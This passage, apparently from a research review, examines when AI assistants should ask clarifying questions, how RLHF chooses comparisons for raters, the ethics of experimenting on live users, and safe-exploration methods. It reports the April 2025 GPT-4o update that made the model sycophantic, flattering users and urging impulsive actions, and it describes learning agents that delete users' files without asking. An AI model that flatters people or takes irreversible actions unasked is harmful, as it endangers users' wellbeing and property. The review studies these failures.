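| 0.9 | 0.47 | Archive | 3.7 |
| 0.98 | 0.14 | Archive | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | Delete | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | Delete | 0.2 |

The assistant is most uncertain when the probability that the user wants the files deleted is 0.5, but asking helps most when it is about 0.98. At that point deleting is still too risky without an answer, so the assistant archives the files and gives up 4 points nearly every time. It should ask whenever the probability is between 0.1 and 0.995. If it stopped asking once it was 95 per cent sure, it would miss the cases where a question helps most. One of these is the user who stayed silent for three months, where the probability is 0.986 and asking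 is better than either deleting or archiving.

Now suppose the probability is 0.9 and the answers are right 84 per cent of the time. An answer then removes about 30 per cent of the assistant's uncertainty, but its value is zero because the assistant archives the files whichever answer it gets.

A fact can change how well things will turn out without changing the best action. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of 43 planning tasks. An agent has to choose a blend of ingredients for candy. The true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about that price. The true price of maltose does change the best blend.

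In theory, a free answer can't make an agent's expected result worse, since the agent could always ignore it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this for assistants that weigh a fixed set of actions, and note that a question helps only if some answer would change the agent's action. They also show that choosing questions by how much they reduce entropy is a special case of the same calculation, in which the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the truth replaces the user's reward, so the agent is rewarded only for certainty.

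Dong and colleagues tested the rule with varying stakes. In one of their games, an agent either identifies one of 100 animals for a reward of 1 or diagnoses one of 15 diseases from a patient's messages for a reward of 10. If a question costs 0.05 and raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points, it is worth 0.04 for the animal and 0.4 for the disease. The agent should therefore stop asking about the animal sooner, whereas an agent using a single confidence threshold would treat the two alike. Across four kinds of task, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

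It did less well when the penalty for asking was high. In one series of tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, where each question carried a penalty of 0.2, the agent averaged −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs would not lose on average by following this rule, so the language model had probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The models were less well calibrated on diagnosis than on animals, and errors mattered more in diagnosis.

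### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced REVOIR, which applies the same reasoning to requests in ordinary language. At each turn, it

1. has a language model propose and score possible meanings of the request (five in one experiment), which gives a rough posterior;
2. drafts a response and scores it under each of these hypotheses to estimate the value of acting now;
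3. drafts several questions and, for each one, simulates the user's reply under every hypothesis, updates the posterior and scores the response it would then give;
4. subtracts the effort of reading the question and answering it;
5. asks the best question if this is worth more than acting now, and otherwise acts.

One test used ADAPT, a simulated household in which an agent cooks meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given a few users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 59 per cent of preferences for those users and 56 per cent for new ones. A policy fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR needed no training, and it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask while cooking.

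REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Part of that improvement must come from the examples and from how REVOIR keeps track of what it has learned. Choosing when to ask can't explain the difference, because the other agent had more answers to work with. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched the agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

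#### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Sometimes the agent can act first and let the user correct it. Suppose the assistant archives the old files and tells the user, who can then delete or restore them at a cost of 0.5. A user who wants the files gone gets 9.5, and one who wants them kept gets −0.5. The average is 8.5, which is better than the 8.0 from asking first. This doesn't work if the assistant deletes the files right away, because they would already be lost when the user corrects it.

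REVOIR makes this comparison by including the value of a possible correction in the value of acting. It was tested on ambiguous factual questions, in a setting where a wrong answer did no lasting harm. With a generous word budget, a small language model asked 5.6 questions on average when its first answer ended the conversation. When the user could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections. With a tight budget, allowing corrections slightly raised the total number of questions and corrections, from 1.9 to 2.2. An agent that asked until its entropy was low asked more questions when it could be corrected, 9.9 instead of 3.9, and also received two corrections.

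The users were simulated by another language model, and real people may give less helpful corrections. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person in charge of a planning task, who knows facts that the agent lacks. In 43 per cent of their replies to a wrong plan, participants rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact needed to fix it, compared with 7 per cent for a standard simulated user. REVOIR does seem to cope with some unhelpful replies, as it kept its accuracy when simulated users brushed off a fifth of its questions with answers such as "just go with your best guess".

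#### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether models given more time to think would work out on their own when to ask questions. As they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, it asked fewer questions, and above the "low" setting it asked very few. Its answers didn't consistently improve. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to refine its answer to whatever it had assumed the user meant.

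When a user asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions instead of asking which one the user meant. Such answers scored higher than those of any agent that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. Like archiving, a long list does fairly well under every hypothesis. An agent that has to book one flight or send one email can't hedge in this way.

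### When to ask during a long task

An answer also loses value as the agent commits to a course of action. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at one of five points during the work, in more than 6,000 runs. The table shows the chance of at least one success in three attempts on a set of tasks that use software tools.

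| When the agent gets the missing information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that learning the goal loses nearly all its value after 10 per cent of the work, while learning an input, such as which data source to use, stays useful until about halfway. On these tasks the contrast is weaker, since for both goals and inputs about three-quarters of the benefit at the 10 per cent mark has gone by the 30 per cent mark. The benefits differed more in size, as an early answer about the goal raised the success rate by 0.38 and one about an input by only 0.13. Late information about inputs was worse than none, perhaps because it led the agent to disrupt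 nearly finished work. In a set of programming tasks, though, learning about a missing rule still helped after 90 per cent of the work.

Gulati and colleagues then let three models from late 2025 decide for themselves whether and when to ask, and all three had poor timing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Timing matters even more in the example of the old files, where the value of the answer falls from 3.7 to zero in a single step.

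### When several agents share one person

Many people now run several agents at once, so a question from one agent can delay the answer to another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose agents each handle a purchase and each lack one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In every period, an agent can search old records for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question, which it withdraws if it finds the answer first. The manager is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

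Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking the manager sooner. It can work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching the records takes time away from that work. An agent with nothing else to do loses less by searching first. In one of their examples, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent when one unit of other work is added.

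They also prove that no score calculated for each task separately can always identify which question the manager should answer first. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the manager should answer A while B's agent searches. If a third task arrives that only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find the answer itself and leave the manager free for the third question.

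Wang and colleagues' own policy estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. Over 864 simulated cases, its total cost was on average 0.07 per cent above the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 per cent below that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model leaves out the danger of guessing, because an agent can't finish a purchase without the requirement, so a missing answer causes delay and never a wrong purchase. If an agent could go ahead on a guess, the policy would also have to count the expected harm of leaving its question at the back of the queue.

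### Needless questions and missed ones

If one action is best under every hypothesis the agent takes seriously, the value of information is zero and the agent should act. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) tested whether models recognise such cases. In one type of problem, a group is choosing an apartment and one member hasn't said which of two options they prefer. The agent should choose an apartment if it wins either way, and ask if the winner depends on the missing preference. If no apartment meets the group's requirements, asking about preferences won't help, so the agent should propose the smallest change to the requirements that makes a choice possible.

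Half of the 4,320 problems needed no intervention. GPT-6 Astra handled about 93 per cent of all the problems correctly, but 303 of its 321 errors came from the half where it should have just acted. So did 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors. These errors depended heavily on the instructions. On a separate set of paired problems, Astra got both problems in a pair right 77 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent when the prompt specified what each kind of response had to contain.

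Li and colleagues' rule doesn't depend on how much a question costs or how much the answer would improve the result. With the old files, no action is best under both hypotheses, so an assistant following the rule would ask even if the interruption cost 5. Archiving without asking would then be better, since the answer is worth only 3.7.

Models also fail to ask about things that matter. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, some hidden facts change the best plan and others only seem to. For example, one vehicle in a transport task must return by 10:00, which rules out the obvious route, while another must return by 10:40, which affects nothing. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of those that didn't. The strongest, GPT-6.1 Sol, planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but when it had to ask for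 them, its first plan was impossible to carry out in 58 per cent of tasks. On the larger problems, it asked about 11 questions per task and still learned only 37 per cent of the facts that mattered.

Asking is harder in the benchmark than it often is in practice, because the person answers only questions about specific objects and gives no useful reply to "Is there anything else I should know?" It was also hard to tell in advance how useful some facts would be. In the transport task, a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference by itself but changed the best plan once the agent knew the other facts. REVOIR could miss a fact like this because it looks only one step ahead.

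### What questions cannot reveal

A question can't help if the user doesn't know the answer either. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot helping a person who learns what they like only by trying things. The robot sees what the person chooses but not how much they enjoy it. People who choose better on their own don't always do better with the robot's help, because their choices may show less clearly what they have enjoyed so far. In such cases the user has to try things to learn what they want, but this needn't be dangerous. For example, a user who isn't sure whether they need their old files can archive them and go without them for a few months.

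Other preferences form only when people see what is available. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark of shopping and travel tasks, calls these "triggered" preferences. Someone looking for running shoes may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates, but want them once the agent mentions a pair that has them. The simulated users reveal such a preference only when the agent brings up the relevant feature, so general questions don't uncover it. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 80 per cent of the preferences that users already had but hadn't mentioned, and only 23 per cent of the triggered ones. Triggered preferences were the hardest kind for all five models in those tasks. In the travel tasks, preferences that the agent couldn't satisfy and had to renegotiate were about as hard. Prompting the models to consider at every step whether they were unsure of the user's preferences made no consistent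 difference.

Users can also agree to something without foreseeing the harm. Suppose every user answers the assistant's question sincerely, but a fraction f of those who say "delete" have forgotten that the folder contains something they need. Asking and then obeying is worth 8 − 189f, while archiving without asking is worth 5.3 − 6.3f, so archiving is better once f exceeds about 1.5 per cent. Repeating the question might catch a slip of the finger, but it wouldn't help here, because the user would still have forgotten and would give the same answer.

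Showing the user a list of the files might remind them of something they have forgotten. If 3 per cent of those who say "delete" have forgotten something, asking and obeying is worth only about 2.3, and archiving about 5.1. If reading the list reduces the value by 2 and always reminds the user of what they need, showing it before asking for a decision is worth about 5.7. But the list helps only with harms that the user can recognise by looking. If another program depends on one of the files and neither the user nor the assistant knows this, the user will read the list and still say "delete".

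## Learning from raters, hypothetical cases or live users

A user who is willing to delete some old files might reconsider after seeing a program fail without them. An assistant could show this safely by running the deletion on a copy of the disk or by predicting the result. Reviewing a bad action takes only a moment of the user's attention, however much damage the real action would do. Companies rely on this when they pay people to judge a language model's answers before anyone acts on them.

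### Judging behaviour that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a three-step method for an agent that knows neither the rewards nor which states are unsafe. The user knows both but has limited time to answer questions.

1. The agent gathers data on how its environment responds to actions, and learns to predict what will follow from each action. The user takes no part in this.
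2. The agent uses these predictions to invent short sequences of behaviour, and the user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the agent keeps inventing new cases until the user is satisfied with the predictions.
3. The agent goes to work, planning with what it has learned about consequences and rewards.

Ideally the agent would choose the cases with the highest value of information, but calculating that value would mean averaging over every possible sequence of behaviour, so Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes.

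| What the agent looks for | Why | What this produced in a car-racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on which the networks disagree | The label is likely to change their predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Behaviour with the highest predicted reward | The networks may be wrong to rate it so highly | The car drives down the road and turns |
| Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward | Ordinary data contain few examples of danger | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
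| Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | The networks' doubts are unreliable early on | The car stands still |

The main safety test used a square map with a goal and a trap. The agent trained in a corner far from the trap, then had to start in the corner nearest to it. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without visiting any of them, and its agent never entered the trap. The two comparison methods could collect feedback only on places they had reached during training. They learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

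ReQueST also let the user correct a mistake in the predicted rewards before the agent acted on it. The early demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, so the networks predicted even higher rewards for continuing in that direction past the goal. When the agent searched for behaviour with the highest predicted reward, it proposed doing this. The user labelled the behaviour neutral, and the networks stopped making the error.

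The map was a very favourable test because Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement into the agent by hand, let it ask about any position, and used a simulated user who gave labels without error. The racing game was harder because the agent had to learn from data how images of the road would change. When it could invent sequences freely, it produced incomprehensible ones, so they restricted it to realistic driving. It still did better than the comparison methods, which seldom produced examples of the car leaving the road. On the map, and in a separate test on handwritten digits, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse, when the agent faced only the situations it had trained in. Hypothetical cases are most useful when the agent will later face situations missing from its ordinary experience.

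In these experiments the agent first learned a model of its environment by acting at random, which may lead it into unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues reply that one such model can serve many later tasks, and that designers could train it on safe demonstrations by experts or on records of past failures.

The example of the old files shows how good the predictions have to be. Suppose that 3 per cent of the users who answer "delete" don't know that another program needs one of the files, and that a preview of the deletion takes as much effort to read as a list of the files. If the preview reveals a fraction m of these problems, it is worth about 0.33 + 5.4m, while archiving without asking is worth 5.1. So the preview is the better choice only if it reveals at least 89 per cent of the problems, and a preview that just shows the folder disappearing reveals none of them.

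### Exploration in training language models

Human judges also guide the training of language models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(the rater prefers answer 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, the version it started from.

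With raters, exploration means deciding which answers to show them. A terrible answer wastes only one comparison, because the next one starts afresh. The assumptions about recovery that fail for a deleted file are therefore reasonable here. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) uses them to prove that the regret of posterior sampling grows only as √T. The proof requires every step's reward to lie between 0 and 1 and every episode to begin in the same state.

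RLHF also removes the worst fault of posterior sampling, which is that it never asks the human anything, because every pair of answers shown to a rater is a question. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested a version called double Thompson sampling. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 100 candidate answers. The agent drew one reward function from its posterior and took the answer that scored highest under it, then repeated this until it had a different second answer. It needed far fewer comparisons than an agent that showed the rater two of the model's answers at random, and it did better than an agent that always chose the pair with the most uncertain outcome. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that always choosing the most uncertain pair may waste comparisons on refining the scores of answers already known to be poor.

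#### Why optimism is harder to use

Optimism has been harder to carry over. Several methods train the reward model with a bonus for scores under which the best policy would do well. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the common form of this bonus has no effect on the policy. A rater's choices reveal only the differences between scores, so training can increase the bonus by raising every answer's score equally, which leaves the policy unchanged. With some other penalties for moving away from the reference model, the bonus discourages exploration by favouring answers that the reference model already gives often. Training with the paper's corrected bonus, which favours rare answers, generally did better than training with no bonus.

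Other versions avoid this problem by measuring each score relative to a fixed policy, but they can still choose uninformative comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example in which one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. The agent is unsure how the two poor answers compare with the good one, so it optimistically favours both and shows them to the rater as a pair. The rater's choice gives the agent no information about how either compares with the good answer, so the agent stays as optimistic as before.

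Li and Yan prove that the agent has at least a 16 per cent chance of losing 1/2 or more in every round from the second to round exp(r/β)/2, where r is the highest possible reward and β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference model. They report that the best β for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, was about 0.01 to 0.02. If r is 1 and β is 0.02, the agent could remain stuck for more than 10²¹ rounds. As a remedy, they propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the rater's choice gives information about what the agent is unsure of.

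#### Matching 200,000 labels with under 20,000

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report the largest reduction in the amount of rater feedback needed. They trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on a wide range of prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks each estimated how likely a rater was to prefer one answer to another. The rater then saw the pair on which those estimates varied most. After every 64 choices, the team updated both the reward model and the language model.

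With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method did as well as ordinary training with 200,000. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the most informative pair of answers was "positive" and "Neutral." The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because a rater's choice between those two can teach the model almost nothing about the comment.

Asghari and colleagues found large gains from updating the models throughout, whereas the ordinary method gathered all its choices before any training. Choosing pairs by uncertainty brought further gains. They chose pairs in much the same way as the agent that lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024. This approach may have worked better this time because the answers came from a model that kept improving, so fewer comparisons involved clearly poor answers.

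The choices came from a simulated rater, a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same simulator judged the results, so the experiment shows that the method learns the simulator's preferences quickly, but not how much of this efficiency would remain with people, who get tired and disagree with one another. Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million choices would be as useful as a billion, but this thousandfold gain is an extrapolation from their curves.

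#### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that an agent can learn efficiently without an exploration bonus or an estimate of its own uncertainty. After each choice, the agent fits its estimates to the data and adopts the policy that looks best. Over T choices, its regret grows as log T, more slowly than the √T of ordinary bandit theory.

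The proof depends on the penalty for leaving the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward function f has the form

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(η f(answer)),

where π₀ is the reference model and a larger η means a weaker penalty. Since f can vary only between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than exp(η) times as likely as it was under the reference model, or less than exp(−η) times as likely. With η = 1, these limits are 2.7 and 0.37. The agent therefore never gives up on any answer that the reference model might produce. A greedy agent in an ordinary bandit problem can abandon a good option after one bad result, but this one will try it again.

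"Greedy" is a slightly misleading name, because the agent keeps choosing at random, and in Wu and colleagues' algorithm the second answer in every pair comes from the reference model. The regret bound contains a factor of exp(η). At β = 0.02, η is 50 and the factor exceeds 10²¹, so the guarantee has no practical use when the penalty is that weak. In their simulations, with six possible actions and η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than optimism.

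This is compatible with the large savings that Asghari and colleagues found. The proof concerns how regret grows in the long run, so one method can still need many times more data than another. Asghari and colleagues also penalise distance from a moving average of recent models, so their model can gradually move much further from its starting point than the proof permits.

The property that makes greedy sampling sufficient would be a serious fault in an agent whose actions have real consequences. Suppose a reference policy deletes the old files one time in 1,000. With η = 1, the best regularised policy still deletes them at least one time in about 2,700, however bad the result. A rater can reject these attempts, but a user would lose the files.

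### What raters leave out

A choice between two answers shows which one the rater prefers, but not by how much. Suppose raters imagine the old files as their own and compare deletion with archiving, and 90 per cent choose deletion because they would want the files gone. The Bradley–Terry model then scores deletion higher by ln 9, or about 2.2, although archiving is better by 16.3 on average. More comparisons would only make the reward model more certain of the wrong ranking, and choosing the comparisons more cleverly would make it certain sooner.

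Labels such as "unsafe" preserve some of the missing information. ReQueST assigned a good step a value of 1 and an unsafe one −10. With those values, deletion would average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, so the agent would choose to do nothing. But the agent learns only which outcomes are bad from the user, because the designers set how bad they are when they chose the −10.

Raters can't tell the assistant what a particular user wants either. At most, they can establish that nine people in ten want such files deleted, which was the assistant's starting estimate, so it would still have to archive the files or ask the user.

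Some harm also appears only after the rating. A rater may read that the assistant has freed up four gigabytes, but will not see the user look for a deleted tax record six weeks later. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to judge behaviour whose effects take a long time to unfold, such as courses of drug treatment or the running of public transport. Showing the rater predicted consequences would help only if the predictions extend far enough ahead.

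Finally, raters see only the cases that somebody has collected or that a model can generate. Asghari and colleagues used 202,000 prompts from a company collection that covered writing, coding, science and many other subjects. Users of a released model may still bring it problems unlike any of those prompts.

### Trying it on live users

Real users supply the missing cases and live with the consequences, so their reactions could in principle correct raters' mistakes, but the users also bear the harm. Suppose an assistant decides what to do with one folder of old files for each of a million users, whose wishes vary independently.

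| What the assistant does | Users who lose wanted files | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, then follows the answer | 0 | 8.0 million |
| Archives | 0 | 5.3 million |
| Explores at random, ε = 0.1 | about 3,300 | 4.6 million |
| Uses posterior sampling | about 90,000 | −9.9 million |
| Is optimistic | about 100,000 | −11 million |

Learning from the first complaints would help only if they arrived before the remaining decisions were made. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*, a guide for researchers who run field experiments, says adaptive designs are poorly suited to interventions whose outcomes all arrive at once, such as a campaign to raise turnout in a single election. An update that reaches every user within a day or two has the same problem. If the company first tried posterior sampling on 1,000 users and waited for complaints, about 90 people would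 lose files they wanted, instead of 90,000. Asking those 1,000 users instead would reveal just as much without harming anyone.

#### The sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company recognised that this could endanger people's mental health or encourage risky behaviour.

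The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

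Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

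The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company could withdraw the model within days, but it could not take back advice that people had already followed, and it has not said how many were harmed.

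This failure happened even though OpenAI consulted real users. It asked them for much the same thing as it would ask a rater, an immediate judgement of an answer, so it learned little about how the answer affected them later. For example, a person whose anger the model has just endorsed may well press thumbs-up. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback.

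An A/B test of the file assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that users approve of a deletion unless they have noticed a loss, and that only a fifth of those who wanted their files notice before the test ends. Deletion then gets 98 per cent approval. If a tenth of the users who wanted the files gone dislike finding an archive instead, archiving gets 91 per cent. The company would choose deletion, although its expected value is −11, and a larger test would make the company more confident in the same choice.

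OpenAI also found that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Its plans included treating behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when A/B tests look good, giving more weight to testers' impressions, and trying some models first on users who volunteer.

### When is it acceptable to experiment on users?

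Companies had experimented on users long before this. In a 2016 workshop talk, *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues considered systems that decide for themselves which experiments to run. They proposed three requirements with a long history in medical research: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimising their risk) and justice (distributing the risk fairly). They considered the matter urgent because these systems were reaching transport and healthcare, on which large populations depend, and because some common safeguards might not work on these systems.

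#### Consent

Universities must normally submit experiments on people to an ethics board and obtain informed consent. Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* that companies don't have to meet the same standards for A/B tests, and that ethics reviews of these tests are rare. Polonioli and colleagues propose that every test should respect people's choices, treat them fairly, avoid harming them and do some good. They don't think every A/B test is ethically troubling, but they want companies to check each one for risks.

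Two objections to asking for consent have little force when an assistant experiments with deleting users' old files. Asking about every small change would be tiresome, but few users would resent a question before their documents are put at risk. Knowing about a test may change how people behave, but it doesn't change whether they need a tax record. The consent has to mention the possible loss, so agreeing to "help improve our products" is not enough.

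#### Genuine uncertainty

Medical ethics allows a doctor to assign treatments at random only under a condition called equipoise. London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, describes two versions. In the older one, the individual researcher must have no idea which treatment is better. That requirement would stop almost any trial after the first few results. In the other, clinical equipoise, informed experts must honestly disagree about which is better, and every treatment in the trial must be one that some of them would recommend for the patient.

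London defends trials that assign more patients to whichever treatment is doing better, as Thompson proposed in 1933. Critics object that once the results favour one treatment, the trial knowingly gives some patients the worse one. London answers that the share of patients assigned to each treatment can represent the size of the group of experts who recommend it, rather than one doctor's beliefs. These groups grow or shrink as evidence arrives, and on this view a patient may properly receive a treatment that any of them still recommends.

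The same account includes a strict limit, which London calls "no impermissible gambles". If it would be wrong to give someone a treatment outright when a better one is available, it is also wrong to include that treatment in a lottery, however small its probability. Posterior sampling breaks this rule in the old-files example. The assistant is uncertain about the user's wishes, but no informed adviser would recommend deleting the files unasked when archiving is possible, so even a 1 per cent chance of deletion is unacceptable.

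Uncertainty about values therefore justifies an experiment only if it also leaves us unsure which action to take. In OpenAI's case, the disagreement between the testers' impressions and the A/B results could have justified another small trial with volunteers, but it was a poor reason to give the new model to everyone.

#### Fair sharing of risk

When an agent learns as it goes, later users benefit from what happened to earlier ones. Suppose all users want the same thing done with their old files, and the assistant serves them one at a time by posterior sampling, receiving each user's response before serving the next. The first user has a 9 per cent chance of losing wanted files, the second 0.9 per cent and the third 0.09 per cent. Total regret is low, but almost all the risk falls on whoever happens to come first.

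Critics of adaptive medical trials make the same complaint about patients who enrol early. London's requirement of equal regard forbids showing less concern for some participants to help others or advance science. If every option is acceptable, an early participant may be unlucky but still receives proper care, whereas in the old files example the first user gets something nobody should have been given.

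Using volunteers distributes risk more fairly, because they have agreed to bear it. But they may differ from the people most likely to be harmed. Someone who signs up to test a chatbot is probably not in the middle of a crisis, and someone who tests file software may keep better backups than most people.

A company can still test many things under these conditions. It could vary how long the assistant keeps archived files easy to retrieve, or compare two ways of telling users where the files are. People may reasonably disagree about which is better, and a user who gets the worse version can still recover every file.

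## Safe exploration within known limits

An assistant can experiment with ways of archiving files because it can put the files back. Research on safe exploration generalises this idea by letting an agent try new actions only within limits that keep any damage small or recoverable. Much of this work began with robots, whose designers could usually say in advance what counted as damage.

### Keeping a way back

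A skier exploring a new mountain should stay out of a valley that has no lift. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) formalizes this idea. Suppose someone may call the agent home at any moment. Its exploration plan is δ-safe if some return plan would then bring it home with probability at least δ, averaged over the possible moments of recall and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings.

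Simpler rules for safe exploration fail. A list of safe places doesn't account for how often the agent visits them. Crossing a frozen lake once may be safe enough, but crossing it every day is not. Knowing that a way back exists doesn't help if the agent can't tell which of two paths it is. Planning with an average of the possible maps is also unsafe. If a gate is either always open or always locked, with equal probability, the gate on the average map opens on half of all attempts, so the agent wrongly expects to get through eventually if it keeps trying.

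Deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that a planner can check quickly. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover that could drive down slopes too steep for it to climb back up.

| Required chance of getting back | Information gained about the terrain (fall in entropy) |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
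| 70% | 35,975 |

Without the rule, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. It therefore learned more than twice as much with the rule, even at the strictest level of caution in the table.

This approach is attractive when the assistant is unsure of the user's values, because it can check whether it can restore a folder without knowing whether the user wants it. But restoring the disk doesn't always undo the harm. If the assistant archives a folder an hour before the user needs it for a presentation, putting it back the next day is too late. The rule also doesn't account for the stakes. If a backup service can recover a deleted folder nine times in ten, deletion passes at δ = 0.9 whether the folder holds old screenshots or the only copy of a thesis.

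### Growing a set of safe actions

An agent can sometimes judge a new action by its similarity to actions it already knows to be safe. In the method of Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, the agent starts from a few states known to be safe and measures a safety score as it moves. It certifies a new state s if some state s′ that it has already certified satisfies

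l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where l(s′) is a cautious estimate of the score at s′, d is the distance between the states, L is the fastest the score can change with distance, and h is the lowest acceptable score. Suppose a rover can handle slopes of up to 25 degrees, the ground beneath it slopes at no more than 10, and the slope can change by at most 3 degrees per metre. Everything within 5 metres then meets the limit.

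The agent enters a state certified as safe only if it can get there and back through other certified states. Among the states whose measurements could enlarge the certified set, it chooses those it is most uncertain about. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this method never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

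They also used a map of Mars, this time with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Their method explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit tried to cross the crater's edge. In these tests the rover limited its risk at each step rather than over the whole journey, because the full guarantee would have made it too conservative. Small risks at each step add up, so the theorem's lifetime guarantee doesn't apply to these experiments.

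### Spending only a surplus

A company may want to test new designs for its website but be unable to afford a large fall in revenue. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require the agent's total expected reward to stay above a fixed share of what a familiar baseline would have earned:

μ(action 1) + … + μ(action t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t, for every round t.

Here μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and α is the share of it the company is willing to risk. The agent's budget is the left side minus the right side, and each round of the baseline adds αμ₀ to it. The agent picks the action with the highest plausible reward, then calculates the lowest plausible budget that would remain after taking it. If that budget is negative, the agent uses the baseline instead.

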